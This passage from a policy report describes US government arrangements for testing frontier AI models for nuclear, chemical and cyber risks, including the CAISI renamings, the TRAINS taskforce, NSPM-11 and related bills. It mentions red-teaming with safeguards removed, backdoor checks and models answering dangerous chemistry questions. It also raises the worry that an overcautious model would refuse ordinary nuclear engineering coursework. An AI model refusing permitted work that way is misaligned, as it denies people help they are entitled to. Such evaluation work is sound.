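The most obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a company could decline to take part. The companies most willing to be tested may also be the most careful, so voluntary tests could miss the models that most need them. But a developer has a good reason to cooperate on tests for nuclear danger, because it cannot lawfully do the whole test itself. Anthropic took part for more than a year without any legal duty. Trump's government has also kept testing voluntary for models' hacking abilities, under a framework the White House completed in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government can also endanger a partnership that a company wants to continue.

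Critics can also object that outsiders cannot check the results. A reader of Anthropic's system card cannot tell whether NNSA's tests were hard, whether Claude did well on them or whether anyone fixed the problems they found. Both sides benefit from describing the partnership as a success. DOE had to judge in the yearly assessment whether its methods were adequate, but this was not an independent review.

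The argument for secrecy is that publishing the tests would defeat their purpose. An attacker would learn which model to use even from a statement that one had done worse than another. People with clearances could still check the tests independently. For example, one weapons laboratory could repeat another's test, or congressional staff could examine the yearly assessment.

This is a good reason to keep the questions, the answers and the weaknesses of current models secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold basic facts, such as how many models NNSA has tested, whether it fine-tuned them and whether it met the 30-day target. The classifier shows that NNSA and a company can publish a method and error rates without revealing the secrets behind them.

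Secrecy also makes it harder to act on the results, since the institute might have to pass on a warning it could not fully explain. NNSA avoided this with Anthropic by dealing with the company directly and writing guidance its staff could lawfully read. But if guidance is vague, a developer that does not know exactly what to block may block too much. Anthropic worried that an overcautious model would refuse to help with ordinary nuclear engineering coursework.

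Finally, the work needs people and computers, but neither the testing instructions in NSM-25 nor the Department of Energy's announcement of its new duties set aside money for them. NNSA could pay for tests from its existing programs, and automated evaluations are cheap to repeat once someone has written them. Red-teaming is more expensive because it takes the time of cleared nuclear experts who have other work to do. Companies now release several major models a year, often in more than one version, and NNSA would need those experts again for each new model it wanted to test thoroughly.

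## What changed after the institute was renamed in 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the testing partnership between DOE and Commerce depended on the institute, the TRAINS taskforce it chaired, NSM-25 and the 2024 agreement. The institute has since changed its name twice, and Trump has rescinded NSM-25. The taskforce kept growing until at least May 2026. The 2024 agreement has almost three years left, unless either department has withdrawn.

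### The first renaming

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work stayed the same. CAISI remained part of NIST. It would still sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick also told it to coordinate with DOE and other agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations.

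He wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits nuclear weapons, but this changed nothing for DOE, because NSM-25 was still in force and already kept the institute from testing AI for nuclear risks. It also omits autonomy and loss of control, which is more notable because the 2024 agreement had assigned them to Commerce. The words "such as" leave room for them, but they were no longer a stated priority. CAISI gained other tasks, such as comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and opposing foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

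In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies with expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. This was in tension with NSM-25, which gave DOE the lead on nuclear tests. But the plan's recommendations did not amend the memorandum, so DOE kept its lead for the time being.

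### The taskforce and the May 2026 agreements

TRAINS remained in place after the change of administration. In a note dated May 4, 2026, NIST wrote that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and included participants from more than ten agencies. The founding members came from five departments. NIST did not name the new participants or explain whether it counts, for example, the National Security Agency separately from the Defense Department, so it is hard to tell how much the taskforce had grown.

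The next day, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

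This announcement gives the clearest public account of what TRAINS does. Evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

That last point matters most for DOE, whose nuclear experts need a copy of the model on a classified machine. CAISI led only unclassified evaluations, so members such as DOE or the National Security Agency would presumably run the classified tests. NIST did not mention DOE or nuclear risk in the announcement, or say how many of the 40 evaluations had involved anyone outside CAISI.

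The announcement was online for less than a week. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error page by May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's website. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained why. CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but were not told the reason, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The removal does not mean that the agreements ended, since a company can keep handing over models under an agreement that the government no longer advertises.

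### The fight over who tests

The Next Web connected the deletion to a dispute inside the administration. Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which alarmed national security officials. Some wanted intelligence agencies to test such models before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies than with a civilian standards agency. Other aides opposed almost any regulation.

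Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21 but called off the signing, saying the order might slow American companies down. According to The Next Web, that draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. CIO Dive reported that the only significant change in the order he eventually signed was a review period of up to 30 days instead of 90. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the signed order gives CAISI no mandate.

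That order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable ones. The NSA's director would decide which models crossed the threshold. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives NIST's director only a consulting role and does not name DOE, although the agencies in charge could coordinate with others "as appropriate".

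The order took little away from DOE. It deals with cyberattacks, for which the National Security Agency already led the classified tests, and does not address nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. But Trump also left DOE out of work it might have been expected to do. For instance, he told CISA to help local utilities obtain AI tools for defending their networks, even though DOE is the lead agency for the energy sector.

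Outside critics mostly objected to how much authority the order concentrates in one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the National Security Agency should not both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, because nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. It recommends giving the assessments to federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Most of DOE's national laboratories are also such centers, but the proposal names only ones that work mainly for other sponsors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

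### The end of NSM-25

Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military too dependent on single suppliers. The rescission also ended DOE's testing duties under the memorandum, although neither complaint had much to do with testing AI for nuclear risks.

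| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | Public text of NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | DOE leads and reports to the president every year | Not mentioned |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | DOE, Homeland Security and the institute plan them; DOE hosts a pilot | Not mentioned |
| Contact with AI companies | The institute is the main point of contact | DOE, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies form security partnerships |
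| Common methods for testing | The institute issues guidance | The National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence submit standard methods |

Trump addressed the memorandum to the Secretary of Energy but not to the Secretary of Commerce, and he did not mention the institute. In the White House text, DOE has four main tasks, all shared with other agencies:

- helping to write a plan for more computing power, including high-security AI facilities and an "AI test range", within 90 days;
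- forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft, within 120 days;
- starting joint exchanges of data and models among national security agencies, also within 120 days;
- using the Genesis Mission, the government's program of AI for science, to apply AI to national security.

Two of these could involve testing. The company partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises", but they are meant to protect American technology from theft, including by rivals who train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Such exercises would test whether an outsider can steal a model, and DOE would learn little about whether the model can help someone build a nuclear bomb. The test range is for "national security use cases", which suggests trying out AI that the government wants to use. DOE could still test models for nuclear risks in either setting if a company agreed.

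The public text does not establish that DOE's nuclear duty is over. Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Nuclear testing is the sort of subject the annex might cover, and it could have restored DOE's old duties in full or given them to someone else.

DOE does not need an order to continue testing, either. The memorandum leaves a department's existing legal authority intact, and NNSA was testing Claude months before Biden signed NSM-25. But DOE is no longer obligated to test, unless the annex restored that requirement. The public text of NSPM-11 would not prevent NNSA from assigning its weapons scientists to other work. It also does not require DOE to share its results with the institute within 30 days or to send the president a yearly assessment.

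Another clause may affect the tests of Anthropic's models. Trump told agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to cut off an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", so if DOE decided that the rule covered its contracts with Anthropic, it could still ask to keep the red-teaming.

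The rescission also removed the document the institute had cited as the basis for TRAINS. Biden had never ordered the creation of a taskforce, so Trump had no such order to cancel, and the agencies could keep meeting. But NIST's count of more than ten agencies dates from a month before the rescission, so it is not evidence that they kept meeting afterward.

### Fewer reports, and few leaders

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that Executive Order 14409 assigned a new group tasks that CAISI was already doing.

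US Senator Ted Budd objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers and that they had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd supported a strong role for the National Security Agency but wanted it to work alongside CAISI, and he said the government should publish CAISI's research "to the extent possible".

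The halt was not complete. On July 17, CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so the halt may apply mainly to American models, whose makers share them confidentially. NIST (2026) reported that the model seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or talk it out of its safeguards, although anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can bypass those safeguards.

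The institute has also continued to publish advice on testing AI models. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model adds to what someone could already do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) Comments are due by February 22, 2027, according to a NIST news list. DOE staff who test models for nuclear risks have to measure the same thing, so they could use the guidance even though their own results stay secret.

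The institute now does some of its testing work through private companies. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a particular kind of molecule. Scale developed it under a partnership with the institute that began in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Models got about half of the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). They usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. DOE's laboratories had also offered to test models in chemistry, so the partnership shows that the institute can get expertise elsewhere when the work is unclassified.

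In April 2026 the government hired a director for the institute and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

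The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, so it has to rely on what other agencies bring to the taskforce. This reliance gives DOE's laboratories some influence over what gets tested, but it also means testing may suffer when the labs are busy.

### The second renaming and the White House

In autumn 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The institute's mission hardly changed. NIST's new web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place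 of "AI", and still names DOE as an agency to coordinate with.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, a less visible change that may matter more. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics worry that the White House could politicize the institute's judgments on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The concern is reasonable because Trump has asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and an embarrassing test result would make that policy harder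 to defend. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, but outsiders would be less likely to notice a change now that the institute publishes fewer reports.

Defenders of the arrangement argue that a tiny office gains prominence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. This argument is stronger than it may sound in the case of TRAINS, because the White House can give orders to the taskforce's other members, which the institute cannot do. If a model needed urgent testing for nuclear risks and NNSA was slow to respond, a call from the president's staff would probably achieve more than a request from the institute's acting director.

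Nuclear findings were never going to be public, and under NSM-25 they were supposed to go to the president anyway. The new arrangement poses a greater risk to the institute's unclassified work on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, whose results the public might otherwise have seen.

### The agreement between the departments

The 2024 agreement did not depend on NSM-25, so Trump's rescission of that memorandum did not end it. It remains non-binding, and its five-year term ends in August 2029. If both parties are still in it, it matters more now, because it gives DOE the lead on nuclear and radiological evaluations, which the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention.

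The agreement also relied on two people, Helena Fu at DOE and Elizabeth Kelly at the institute, to maintain contact between the departments. The person in Kelly's old job has changed repeatedly, and an acting director who also runs NIST probably has little time for it.

The departments have since signed another agreement, which is easy to confuse with the first. On August 4, 2026, NIST announced a memorandum of understanding with DOE's Office of Science under the Genesis Mission. Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to bring together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and DOE's laboratories, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. NIST says the goal is to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive within ten years.

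The new agreement covers research with AI in fields such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST will contribute two projects run with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. In the first, AI agents will help to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The second will develop agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water systems and other infrastructure and repair the damage. Neither project involves checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so the agreement shows that NIST and DOE still work together, but not that they still test models together.

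### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle DOE's role by law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a program inside DOE to test advanced AI and make participation mandatory. That would reverse the present arrangement, in which the institute deals with the companies and DOE supplies expertise on request.

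Other proposals would require or encourage testing without involving DOE so directly. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers security tests of frontier models. In July 2026, the Service still described mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would prohibit a developer from deploying its model if it refused to take part in DOE's program. Neither DOE nor the institute has ever had the power to block deployment in this way.
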